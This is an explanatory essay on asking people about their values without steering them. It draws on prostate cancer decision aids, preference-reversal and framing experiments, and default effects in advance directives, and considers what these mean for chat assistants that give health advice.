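# Eliciting a Person's Values Without Steering Them: Lessons from Patient Decision Aids for Conversational AI

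## What it means to ask about values without steering

Values elicitation means asking people questions, or setting them small tasks, to learn what matters to them. Doctors do it before treatments with serious side effects, and AI chat assistants can do it when a user asks what to do. The questions can shape the answers, because people often work out what they want while someone is asking them. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly with patients choosing between treatments.

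### One diagnosis and several reasonable treatments

Consider a man who has just learned that he has low-risk prostate cancer, meaning that the cancer is growing very slowly or not at all. A surgeon can remove the prostate. Doctors can instead irradiate it, either from outside the body, usually five days a week for about two months, or with radioactive "seeds" that they place inside the gland. Or he can choose active surveillance: regular blood tests, scans and biopsies, with surgery or radiation only if the cancer grows. In *Low-risk prostate cancer* (2026), a booklet for men in this position, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) gives these figures for the three main options:

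| Out of 100 men | Active surveillance | External radiation | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die of prostate cancer within 15 years | about 3 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Develop metastases (tumors elsewhere in the body) within 15 years | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Need incontinence pads long term | none, unless treatment follows | about 2 | about 15 |
| Have erection problems in the first months | none, unless treatment follows | 35, lasting in about half of them | 45, usually lasting |
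| Lose control of their bowels | none, unless radiation follows | about 4, mostly within two years | none |

The chance of dying of the cancer is the same in every column, but the best option differs among the other rows. Surveillance spares a man the side effects of treatment for as long as he stays on it. However, he has a somewhat higher chance of metastases, needs repeated biopsies (about 1 in 100 leads to a complication such as an infection) and knows that the tumor is still there. Some men find that knowledge so distressing that they give up surveillance and have the treatment.

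A large randomized trial in the United Kingdom, ProtecT, found a similar pattern. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, followed its 1,643 men for a median of 15 years. According to the review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (2026), 3.1% of the men on monitoring died of prostate cancer, compared with 2.2% after surgery and 2.9% after radiation, and chance could easily produce these differences. Metastases appeared in 9.4% of the monitored men and in about 5% of each of the other groups. More than a third of the participants had higher-risk cancers than the booklet covers, and the monitoring relied mainly on a blood test, so these percentages do not apply directly to a man with confirmed low-risk disease today. Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes after Localized Prostate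 Cancer Treatment*, found that general quality-of-life scores between the seventh and twelfth years were similar in all three groups, but urinary leakage, sexual function and fecal leakage differed by treatment. Similar average scores are little help to a man who has to choose which of these problems to risk.

He can add what matters to him, which may be his sex life, getting through a working day without leaking urine, or not lying awake over the tumor. Each of these is a *value*, meaning something that matters to a person, either in general or in one decision. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods that help patients sort out what matters to them, uses the word just as broadly. It includes feelings about the features of a treatment as well as goals, worldviews and religious or family commitments.

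A *preference* is how desirable a person finds one option compared with the others. "I dread incontinence" expresses a value, while "I would rather have surveillance than surgery" expresses a preference. A man who dreads incontinence may still choose surgery because he dreads metastases more, and a doctor who understands his values perfectly can still guess his preference wrong. To get from his values to a preference, the man has to make tradeoffs, deciding how much of one good thing he would give up for another. *Elicitation* covers any questions or tasks that someone uses to learn a person's values or preferences.

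Doctors call a decision *preference-sensitive* when more than one option is medically reasonable and the best one depends on how the patient weighs the outcomes. Two men with low-risk prostate cancer and identical test results can rightly choose differently, and a doctor who does not know what they care about cannot say which treatment is best for either. By contrast, almost everyone with bacterial meningitis needs antibiotics at once, whatever their values.

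### Shared decision-making and decision aids

The usual answer in medicine is *shared decision-making*, in which clinician and patient combine the medical evidence with what matters to the patient. Witteman and colleagues consider it particularly suitable when the best option differs from person to person. They describe its aim as a decision that rests on good evidence the patient has understood, that fits what the patient cares about, and that people then act on. Doctors can still share their opinions. In Urology Times' *Shared decision-making* (2025), the physician Timothy Daskivich says that the process combines the patient's preferences, the physician's preferences and the clinical evidence, and that physicians must give clear recommendations.

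Consultations are short and the figures are hard to keep in mind, so many clinics use *patient decision aids*, which are booklets, videos or websites that each cover one health decision. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* (2024), a review of trials of these aids, lists three things every aid should do: state the decision, describe the options with their benefits and harms, and help the patient work out which features matter most. The aids prepare patients for the talk with a clinician or support that talk, but do not replace it.

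The IQWiG booklet has all three. It names the choice, tabulates the consequences, and then asks the reader what is important to him. There he finds five statements to mark and rank:

- he wants to be as sure as possible that the cancer is gone;
- he wants to avoid serious complications from treatment;
- he can live with knowing that he has cancer inside his body;
- he finds it difficult to attend involved check-ups;
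- he would like to avoid surgery.

This kind of task is called a *values clarification exercise*. The booklet tells readers that they can add their own thoughts, that there is "no right or wrong decision", and that they should not let anyone pressure them.

The five statements were written with care, but they are still a selection. None of them mentions erections or urine leakage, although in the booklet's figures these are the harms that differ most clearly between surgery and surveillance. The reader has to recognize that "serious complications" includes them. Another careful author might have listed each one separately, and some readers would probably have ranked their concerns differently as a result.

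### Four ways a conversation can change the answer

Suppose the man arrives saying he wants the cancer removed, and an hour later says he would rather wait and see. Whether anyone steered him depends on what changed his answer.

The patient's preference may have changed because he learned new facts. Perhaps he believed that surveillance would cost him years of life, and then learned that about 3 in 100 men die of the cancer whichever option they choose. His old preference rested on a mistake, and correcting it was part of the doctor's job. This is not steering, as long as the facts are relevant and the doctor has not picked them to suit one option. A doctor who mentions that 45 in 100 men have erection problems after surgery, but leaves out the extra metastases under surveillance, has steered him by selecting facts, even though each fact is true.

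He may have learned nothing new and simply thought it through. He remembers how his father hated wearing pads, and realizes that the prospect of wearing them himself bothers him more than the tumor does. The reasons are his, so this is not steering either.

**The manner of asking** includes the wording, the order of the questions, which topics the doctor asks about, and what happens if the patient doesn't answer. The IQWiG booklet reports that about 3 in 100 men will die of the disease and then adds that about 97 will not. A doctor who gave only one of these figures would convey the same fact either way, but the patient's choice might depend on which one he heard. When the manner of asking changes the answer, the doctor has steered the patient, whether or not the doctor meant to.

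A doctor can also steer a patient through pressure, by hurrying him, showing disappointment, or repeating the question until his answer changes. This is usually the easiest kind of steering to notice. The patient may change what he says without changing his mind. The doctor can give a recommendation without pressuring him. If she tells him what she would advise and why, he can examine her reasons and reject her advice. The recommendation becomes pressure when he would lose something by rejecting it, such as her goodwill.

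The effects of reflection are hard to separate from the effects of how a question is asked, because people usually reflect in response to a question, and every question has a topic. If we ask the man how he would feel knowing he still has cancer, he may picture sleepless nights and lean toward surgery. If we ask how he would feel wearing pads at work, he may lean toward surveillance. Both questions are fair, since both concern things that could happen to him, and the reasons he gives afterwards will be sincere whichever one he hears. But he can't easily tell whether the question uncovered a concern or enlarged it.

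Witteman and colleagues list six mental processes that values clarification can support, including noticing which features of the situation affect one's preference, reasoning about the options, and retrieving relevant values from long-term memory. An exercise that supports any of these well will sometimes change people's answers, and it should, so a change of mind is not suspicious in itself. Retrieval can be accurate or inaccurate because the value existed beforehand. But if the man forms his preference for the first time while comparing the options, there is no earlier preference to check it against. An observer also cannot judge the preference by how deliberately he reached it. Witteman and colleagues say explicitly that values clarification does not require people to deliberate rationally about each option, so a gut choice can be legitimate.

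Handing him the table and leaving the room without asking anything would still influence his answer, because someone chose the table's rows. He may also keep whichever worry he walked in with, which could come from a newspaper story or the last relative he spoke to. Since some influence is unavoidable, the useful thing to know is how much his answer depends on who asked.

### Manufactured preferences

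A *manufactured preference* is a stated preference that depends on who asked or how they asked, and that an equally competent and fair questioner would not have found. To test for one, we can imagine such a questioner interviewing the same person, with the same facts and the same amount of time. If the person would still have arrived at the same preference, the first questioner found something about them; otherwise, the interview partly produced the preference.

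The condition about competence and fairness rules out misleading comparisons. A rushed doctor who never mentions incontinence may well hear a different preference than a thorough doctor would, but that difference doesn't show that the thorough doctor steered the patient. Nor does a different answer given to a doctor who is set on operating.

Medical practice contains a rough version of the swap. *The contemporary management of prostate cancer* (2025) advises men who need treatment to see both a surgeon and a radiation oncologist and to discuss the benefits and risks of each suitable treatment. Suppose a man hears the same facts from both, but wants surgery after one visit and radiation after the other. By the definition, both preferences are manufactured, even if both doctors took great care. An accurate note in his file would record that he is torn and what he is torn about. A questioner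 who writes "prefers surgery" overstates how settled his preference is.

The swap has limits as a test. Nobody can carry it out cleanly on one person, because the first interview may affect his answers in the second. Researchers can instead assign similar people at random to different questioners and compare the groups, which can show that the questioning changed some of the answers, but not whose. The comparison also fails if all the questioners share a blind spot, because their results will then agree for the wrong reason. And a manufactured preference can turn out well. The man may be content with the surgery he chose because of a leading question. The objection is that he and his doctor believed the choice reflected his values, when a different and equally good conversation would have led him to choose differently.

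### Why chat assistants raise the question again

A chat assistant is a language model (an AI system trained to produce text) that people talk to. In a poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026), 29% of US adults said they turn to AI chatbots for health information and advice at least once a month. Some of these uses resemble the prostate cancer case. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, found that 22% use chatbots for information about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

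Every reader of the IQWiG booklet sees the same five statements in the same order, so critics can point out what is missing and researchers can test the statements in a trial. A chat assistant writes its questions in response to what the user has just typed, so two men with the same diagnosis may get different questions, as may the same man on different days. The assistant also chooses which considerations to raise, because a reply of a few paragraphs has room for only some of them and no fixed table requires it to cover both metastases and urine leakage. If a man's first message focuses on his fear of the tumor, the next question may do the same, and the side effects may not have come up by the fifth exchange.

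This is more serious when it affects many people. A surgeon who habitually asks first about fear of cancer affects only her own patients, who can get a second opinion. One widely used model with the same habit could push a great many people slightly in the same direction. Asking the model again in a new conversation adds little as a second opinion, because the habit will probably still be there.

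Decision aids also rely on a clinician to catch what the booklet missed, but chat assistants often work without one. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the largest topic, at 27% of that group. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom these people would have asked instead. Transcripts also cannot show what the same person would have told a different questioner, which one would need to know to call a preference manufactured.

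## Preference reversals: evidence that questions help build the answer

To test whether a question affects the answer, psychologists can ask one person two questions that should have the same answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) did this with bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed students pairs of bets and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they showed each bet alone and asked what it was worth in money. Students should have put the higher price on the bet they would rather play, but many put it on the other bet. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*.

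### Two bets worth almost the same

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used the following pair in 1979. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already used it with points instead of dollars.

- The safer bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

A bet's expected value is the average amount it would pay per play over a very long run. To find it, we multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results:

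- Safer bet: (35/36 × 4) − (1/36 × 1) = 139/36, or about $3.86.
- Long shot: (11/36 × 16) − (25/36 × 1.50) = 138.5/36, or about $3.85.

The difference is about a cent, so a person can reasonably prefer either bet. But suppose he would rather play the safer bet, and also says that he would sell it for $4 but wouldn't sell the long shot for less than $5.50. He then prefers to play the bet he prices lower. Economic theories of choice rule this out because they assume *procedure invariance*, which means that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking.

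In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates made imaginary choices between bets of this kind. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of the 173, 127 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Their original preferences had been fairly strong, averaging about 3 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high for the choices they later reversed.

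Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments, one with buying prices and one with real money. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions they report and are percentages of choices rather than people.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
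| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers would also produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it. No combination of error rates could produce figures as lopsided as these.

The real-money experiment was careful, though it had only 14 students. Each student went through the pairs three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The pricing rule gave him a reason to name his true price. After he named a price, a roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for that amount; otherwise he played it. Pricing a bet too high could leave him playing one he would rather have sold, and pricing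 it too low could make him sell for less than it was worth to him. Even so, six of the 14 reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so some of the time.

The experimenter then interviewed these eleven students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safer bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. She could have sold him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and bought that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and in principle she could have repeated the trades until his account was empty. Economists call such a person a *money pump*. Six of the eleven students changed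 an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, and insisted that their answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, which suggests that the earlier result wasn't just due to students being bad at gambling. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) gives the results for one pair of the casino bets, each with an expected value of nine chips. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

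Grether and Plott suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake. They listed thirteen objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. By Slovic's account, they were surprised that the reversals persisted. Later economists raised the payoffs. One put the money on a desk in front of the participant and saw somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

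### Why a price and a choice disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who are asked to price a bet start with the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, and then adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little. This hardly matters for the safer bet, since an almost certain $4 win needs little adjustment. But the price of the long shot should be far below its $16 prize. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above their expected value. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. One student explained that his assessment of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

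The buying-price experiment, whose 49 pairs of bets varied in how much a player could win or lose, supports this explanation. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer bet did. The size of the loss had no comparable effect on their prices. The size of the prize affected their prices but had almost no relation to their choices.

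Tversky, Sattath and Slovic generalized this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). They proposed that the form of the answer changes how much weight each attribute gets, which can reverse a person's ranking even if his opinion of each attribute stays the same. In a made-up example, he scores the safer bet 9 for its odds and 2 for its prize, and the long shot 3 and 8. If the odds get 60% of the weight, the safer bet wins by 6.2 to 5.0. If they get 40%, the long shot wins by 6.0 to 4.8.

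They also predicted which attribute would gain weight. When people choose, they rely more on whatever they consider most important, partly because such a choice is easy to justify. They do this less in a *matching* task, where they fill in the number that would make two options equally good. In one problem, 67% of people choosing between two highway safety programs picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people got the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen that program.

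Slovic and other colleagues later added that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. If so, non-cash prizes should cause fewer reversals. With prizes such as a week of free movies or a dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. When people were offered either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

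Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) disputed the explanation in terms of weights. They argued that people see the odds and payoffs the same way whichever question they are asked, but that the question changes the rule they use to combine them. Under both explanations, the form of the question affects the ranking.

If people choose between treatments the way they choose between highway programs, then when a doctor asks the man with prostate cancer which treatment he wants, his answer will depend mostly on whatever he considers most important, perhaps the chance that the cancer spreads. If she instead asks how many extra cases of metastasis in 100 he would accept to avoid leaking urine, the leakage should count for more in his answer. Both questions are reasonable, and neither adds or hides a fact.

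### How much exists before the question

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described three positions on what people bring to an interview.

- *Articulated values*: people already know what they want on almost any question, so the questioner only has to ask clearly.
- *Basic values*: people have a few general commitments, such as staying independent, and must work out what these imply for each new question.
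- *Partial perspectives*: people have stable views on parts of a problem, but have not fitted the parts together.

A questioner's worst mistake depends on which position is right. If the man has articulated values, more probing can only confuse him. If he has basic values, a quick question will get an answer before he has seen what those values imply, but too much help may lead him to give the questioner's conclusions as his own. If he has partial perspectives, he may consider the problem from only one side. One man can fit all three descriptions. He may know exactly how he feels about hospitals but never have thought about bowel control. Burrows and Brown (2017), in *Eliciting Values In Health Services Research*, point out that researchers' assumptions about people's values lead them to different study designs and often to different conclusions.

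In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for an important decision and later had them pick out the ones that mattered to them. Their own lists had left out nearly half of the objectives they later picked. This fits partial perspectives well, and it means an interviewer who only asks "what matters to you?" and writes down the reply will miss a lot. But some people may have picked an objective because it sounded sensible once they saw it, in which case the prompt added a concern rather than recovering one.

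Slovic goes further than Fischhoff's middle position. He holds that in important, complex or unfamiliar decisions, such as those about surgery, people build their preferences on the spot (*preference construction*) rather than read them off a "master list". He compares this view to that of a baseball umpire who says a pitch is nothing until he calls it. Simon and colleagues (2008), drawing on the research literature, add that people often change their preferences while deciding.

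Slovic also reports reversals in choices between things other than money. In one experiment, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also gave a cash value for each. They tended to choose the air but put a higher value on the computer, and 41% of them reversed in this way. These people presumably still cared about clean air. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue that if people lack preferences in the economist's sense, they still have attitudes, meaning feelings for or against something. For example, a man can strongly dread incontinence without ever having weighed it against anything else.

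Plott drew a different conclusion from the reversals. According to his *discovered-preference hypothesis* (1996), people do have stable preferences but need practice to find them. On this view, people answer an unfamiliar question impulsively at first, then more consistently as they gain experience and see the results. The best evidence for this comes from two experiments that did eliminate preference reversals. Slovic describes them as markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

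These results show that reversals need not be permanent, but they don't show that anyone discovered a preference. A person who keeps losing money because his prices and choices are inconsistent will bring them into line, either by lowering his price for the long shot or by choosing it more often. To show discovery, researchers would have to train similar people in different ways and find that they end up with the same preferences. In any case, the man with prostate cancer gets no practice rounds. If he has the surgery, he will learn how he feels about the side effects when it is too late to choose again. Talking to men who have had each treatment is probably the closest he can get to practice.

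In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) argued that if people have to build their preferences, they can at least build them well. They were writing about surveys that ask how much people would pay to protect nature, and they wanted survey designers to behave "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering something already there. This meant splitting a complicated value into its parts, asking about each one, and combining the answers by a stated method.

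John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade developed the idea in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), which proposes a "building code" for preferences. The code judges a preference by how it was formed, so an interviewer doesn't need to know what the answer was "supposed" to be. The criteria are whether the person considered the relevant options and consequences, understood the numbers, and faced the tradeoffs instead of avoiding them. The paper also recommends asking in more than one format, which would have exposed the reversals at once. Following the code can rule out poor questioning, but two interviews that both meet it could still lead the same man to different treatments.

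### Can a constructed answer be unsteered?

One might conclude that "unsteered" has no meaning here, because a questioner can't distort an answer that didn't exist before the question. On this view, every questioner steers, and the doctor who spends an hour on both sides of the decision is no better than the one who frightens the man into surgery.

But an answer can be new and still not depend on who asks. Someone asked to multiply 17 by 24 probably hasn't memorized the answer, but she works out 408 whether we ask in person or in writing. Some preferences behave like this, though they are less orderly than arithmetic. Suppose the man has never thought about treatments, and any fair interview would lead him to choose surveillance because he could not bear to leak urine at work. He formed that preference during the conversation, but it is still his in a way that a preference that only one of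 those interviews would produce is not. This is why the definition of a manufactured preference compares questioners with one another and doesn't refer to an original preference in the person's head.

Some answers in the gambling data were stable, but identifying them takes care. In the first experiment, students who chose the long shot also put the higher price on it 94% of the time. But students priced the long shot higher in 88% of all cases, so the two answers would mostly have agreed anyway. Students who chose the safer bet also priced it higher 17% of the time. Those answers are better evidence of a real preference, because the pricing question usually produces the opposite answer.

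The answers also have to be independent of the questioner. After the interviews, nine of the eleven students had changed at least one answer, some only under heavy pressure. Any consistency they gained came partly from an experimenter who wanted them to be consistent. A chat assistant that kept pointing out contradictions until the user gave in would get equally consistent answers.

All of this depends on what counts as a fair questioner, which the experiments do not settle. Choosing and pricing both seem fair. Most of the reversals came from people overpricing the long shot, meaning they would have taken less cash for it when offered a direct choice. Slovic warns that this does not make the choice their true preference. We also cannot reject a format just because its answers differ from those of the others, since that would guarantee the agreement we were testing for. Neutral wording is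 not enough to make a questioner fair either. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that neutral question formats suit some values badly, and that people express a wider range of values when the task involves a story. Two neutral questioners can therefore agree because both miss the same values.

The harder case is when fair questioners disagree about what the man prefers and he has to choose anyway. His doctor still has to decide what to ask next, and her question may determine his choice. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work on informed consent Slovic discusses, thought that the doctor is then helping to construct the preference. He argued that she should do so knowingly and without dominating the patient, which takes more back-and-forth than an ordinary consultation allows. He offered no simple rules for doing this.

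## Two experiments on patients: survival figures and a pre-ticked box

Pricing a bet and choosing between bets are different tasks, but two medical experiments suggest that people can be inconsistent even when the task stays the same. In the first, researchers described two cancer treatments either by how many people live or by how many die. In the second, seriously ill patients received a legal form with one answer already marked.

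### Ninety survive or ten die

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that out of 100 people having surgery, "90 live through the post-operative period". Others read that "10 die during surgery or the post-operative period". Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the figures people saw and the choices they made:

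| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survival version: alive after treatment, one year, five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 |
| Mortality version: dead after treatment, one year, five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 |
| Share choosing it after the survival version | 82% | 18% |
| Share choosing it after the mortality version | 56% | 44% |

The two versions give the same information, since subtracting either figure from 100 gives the other. But more than twice as many people chose radiation when they read the figures for deaths rather than survival. This is a *framing effect*, a change in choice caused by describing the same facts in different words.

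These percentages come from 583 of the 1,153 respondents. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, reports a smaller gap for the same experiment, with 25% choosing radiation in the survival version and 42% in the mortality version. The gap is probably smaller because these figures average over more versions of the question, including some that gave life expectancies instead of percentages and some that didn't name the treatments. Surgery was more popular when it was named and when respondents saw life expectancies.

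Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or among business students who knew statistics, than among the patients. According to Research Live's *New frontiers*, 84% of the physicians chose surgery after reading the survival figures, compared with 50% after reading the mortality figures.

### The risk of dying in surgery

Surgery leaves more people alive after five years, but 10 in 100 die at the start. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this early risk seems larger when described as a rise from 0 to 10 deaths than as a fall from 100 to 90 survivors. Prospect theory, their theory of choice, holds that people judge outcomes by their distance from a reference point and become less sensitive to changes further from it. For example, the step from $100 to $200 feels bigger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. Similarly, the 10 surgical deaths are the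 first step from zero when we count deaths, but the last step on a long scale when we count survivors.

The same reasoning applies to the five-year figures, where surgery does better. Surgery has about 55% more survivors than radiation (34 versus 22), but radiation has only about 18% more deaths than surgery (78 versus 66). The mortality version therefore makes surgery's drawback look larger and its advantage look smaller.

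The fear of dying in surgery is real, however the figures are worded. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978), in *Fallacy of the five-year survival in lung cancer*, had interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to any risk of immediate death. Given this aversion, radiation looked like the better plan for several of them, despite its worse long-term survival. So a person who picks radiation after reading "10 die" may be acting on something he really cares about. The wording affects how much weight he gives this fear, and we can't learn the right weight from either version of the figures.

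Macchi and Zulato (2021) offer a simpler explanation in *Numbers do not add up!* They argue that people misread the mortality figures. The 32 deaths by the end of the first year include the 10 from surgery, but a reader may add the figures and get 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 people. The same mistake gives 101 for radiation, so surgery looks worse in the long run too. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with survival figures, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived the operation.

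Macchi and Zulato first repeated the original experiment with 150 Italian students of medicine, statistics and other subjects. In the survival version, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% in the mortality version, and several students complained that the numbers came to more than 100. They then tested a clearer wording ("22 more will have died by one year") with 180 other students. With the old wording, 64% chose surgery in the survival version and 22% in the mortality version. With the new wording, 73% and 71% did. In a third study, which used only mortality figures, about half of the people who saw the old wording said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% for the clearer wordings. Many who chose radiation after reading the old wording cited a long-term benefit that it does not have.

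If this explanation is right, much of the framing effect is a mistake that a doctor can correct without steering the patient. But it probably doesn't explain all of the effect. Woodhead gave American adults the deaths in each separate period, so they had nothing to add up wrongly, and both younger and older participants still showed a framing effect. The gap in the Italian replication was also more than twice the size of the original, so the wording there may have confused more people.

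### How large framing effects are in health decisions

*Describing treatment effects to patients* (Moxey, O'Connell and colleagues, 2003) is a systematic review of the research. People shown survival figures were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery to other treatments as people shown mortality figures (relative risk 1.51, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). The effects were less clear for vaccination and health habits. They were also less convincing, though still present, in the better studies and in studies of actual decisions.

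Some studies have found no effect of framing. In *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, 91 students read short summaries of medical evidence with the results framed positively or negatively. The two groups did not differ in how effective they thought the treatments were or how ready they were to use them. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied 100 real decisions about further treatment for breast cancer. They expected negative framing to go with more aggressive treatment, but found no significant link. However, the physicians tended to describe the outcomes in similar ways, and a study like this cannot show the effect of a different frame if nearly every patient hears the same one.

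Personal experience may also protect people from the framing effect. In Woodhead's study, older adults were less likely to show the effect if they had given or received care or knew someone with cancer. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a later study in which the frame affected choices when people relied on the figures they were given rather than on their own experience. A newly diagnosed patient with no such experience may therefore be the easiest to sway. But experience can also mislead people, for example if the one relative they remember had an unusually bad time.

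### Showing both frames and asking for reasons

The obvious remedy is to give both figures, as the German prostate cancer booklet does. The evidence for this is encouraging but thin. Woodhead describes an experiment by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein (1999) on a choice between drugs, in which seeing both descriptions before choosing reduced the framing effect. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports a study that also tested a third format, the relative reduction in deaths. If a drug lowers deaths from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100, survival rises from 96% to 97%, but the relative reduction in deaths is a quarter. The treatment seemed least beneficial to people who saw survival rates and most beneficial to those who saw the relative reduction. People who saw a combination of formats made the most accurate decisions. Giving only the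 relative reduction is a worse problem than framing, though, because it leaves out how common the deaths were to begin with.

Showing people both figures does not guarantee answers halfway between those the two frames produce, and in one study from the cancer review it did not. People who saw only negative figures found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than did people who saw positive figures or both.

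A second remedy is to ask people for their reasons before they choose. In an experiment by Miller and Fagley (1991), which Woodhead summarizes, people chose between programs to fight a deadly disease. Only those who had to justify their choice beforehand chose similarly under both frames. Sieck and Yates (1997) got the same result with a disease problem but not with a problem about scholarships, and expecting to explain the choice afterwards did not help. Woodhead's own questionnaire for countering the framing effect worked for younger adults but not for older adults, who are most of the people facing this decision.

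Thinking more may also not change a patient's answer. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, a randomized trial in hospital patients with serious illnesses, encouraged some patients to deliberate and made others answer by intuition. The two groups' choices about life support did not differ. The trial did not vary how the choices were framed, so it provides little evidence on whether deliberation can undo a framing effect, but it suggests that telling patients to think harder does little by itself.

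### A form with an answer already marked

McNeil's respondents only had to imagine being ill, but in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) studied real decisions by ill people. They recruited 132 outpatients in Philadelphia who were at least 50 years old and had an incurable chest disease, such as lung cancer. None had an *advance directive*, a legal document recording the care a person wants if they become unable to decide for themselves.

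The researchers randomly gave each patient one of three directives. All three offered the same overall goals, extending life or relieving pain and suffering, and asked about five life-sustaining treatments, such as a feeding tube. One form already had an X beside relieving pain and suffering and beside refusing the treatments, while another had an X beside extending life and beside accepting them. The standard form had no marks. The marked answer was a *default*, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. To reject it, patients crossed it out and initialed another option. A nurse had told them that their form would be chosen at random, that every form allowed the same choices, and that they could change their minds at any time.

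Of the 94 patients whose forms the researchers analyzed, these shares chose comfort or refused treatment:

| | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose comfort as the overall goal | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| Refused a feeding tube | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| Refused cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) | 42% | 32% | 20% |

If we count patients who didn't return a form as not choosing comfort, the shares choosing it as their overall goal become 50%, 47% and 31%. Halpern and colleagues think this understates the effect, since some of these patients presumably did want comfort care. Even the standard form was not quite neutral, because it listed comfort first and people tend to pick the first option.

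Many patients rejected the default. The 43% who crossed out life extension had to make some effort and probably felt strongly. Halpern and colleagues compare this with the US drug insurance program Medicare Part D, where the default plan had a $250 deductible and most people chose a plan with none. But random assignment made the groups similar on average, so the 34-point difference between the two marked forms implies that at least about a third of the patients who returned a marked form would have answered differently on the other.

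After the forms came back, a researcher telephoned the patients, explained the defaults and told them how their form differed from the others. The researcher then read their choices aloud and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Of the 95 patients who had returned a form, two wanted changes. One sent in a new directive that changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other never completed a new one, so nobody changed a choice about care. Two months later, average satisfaction with the planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

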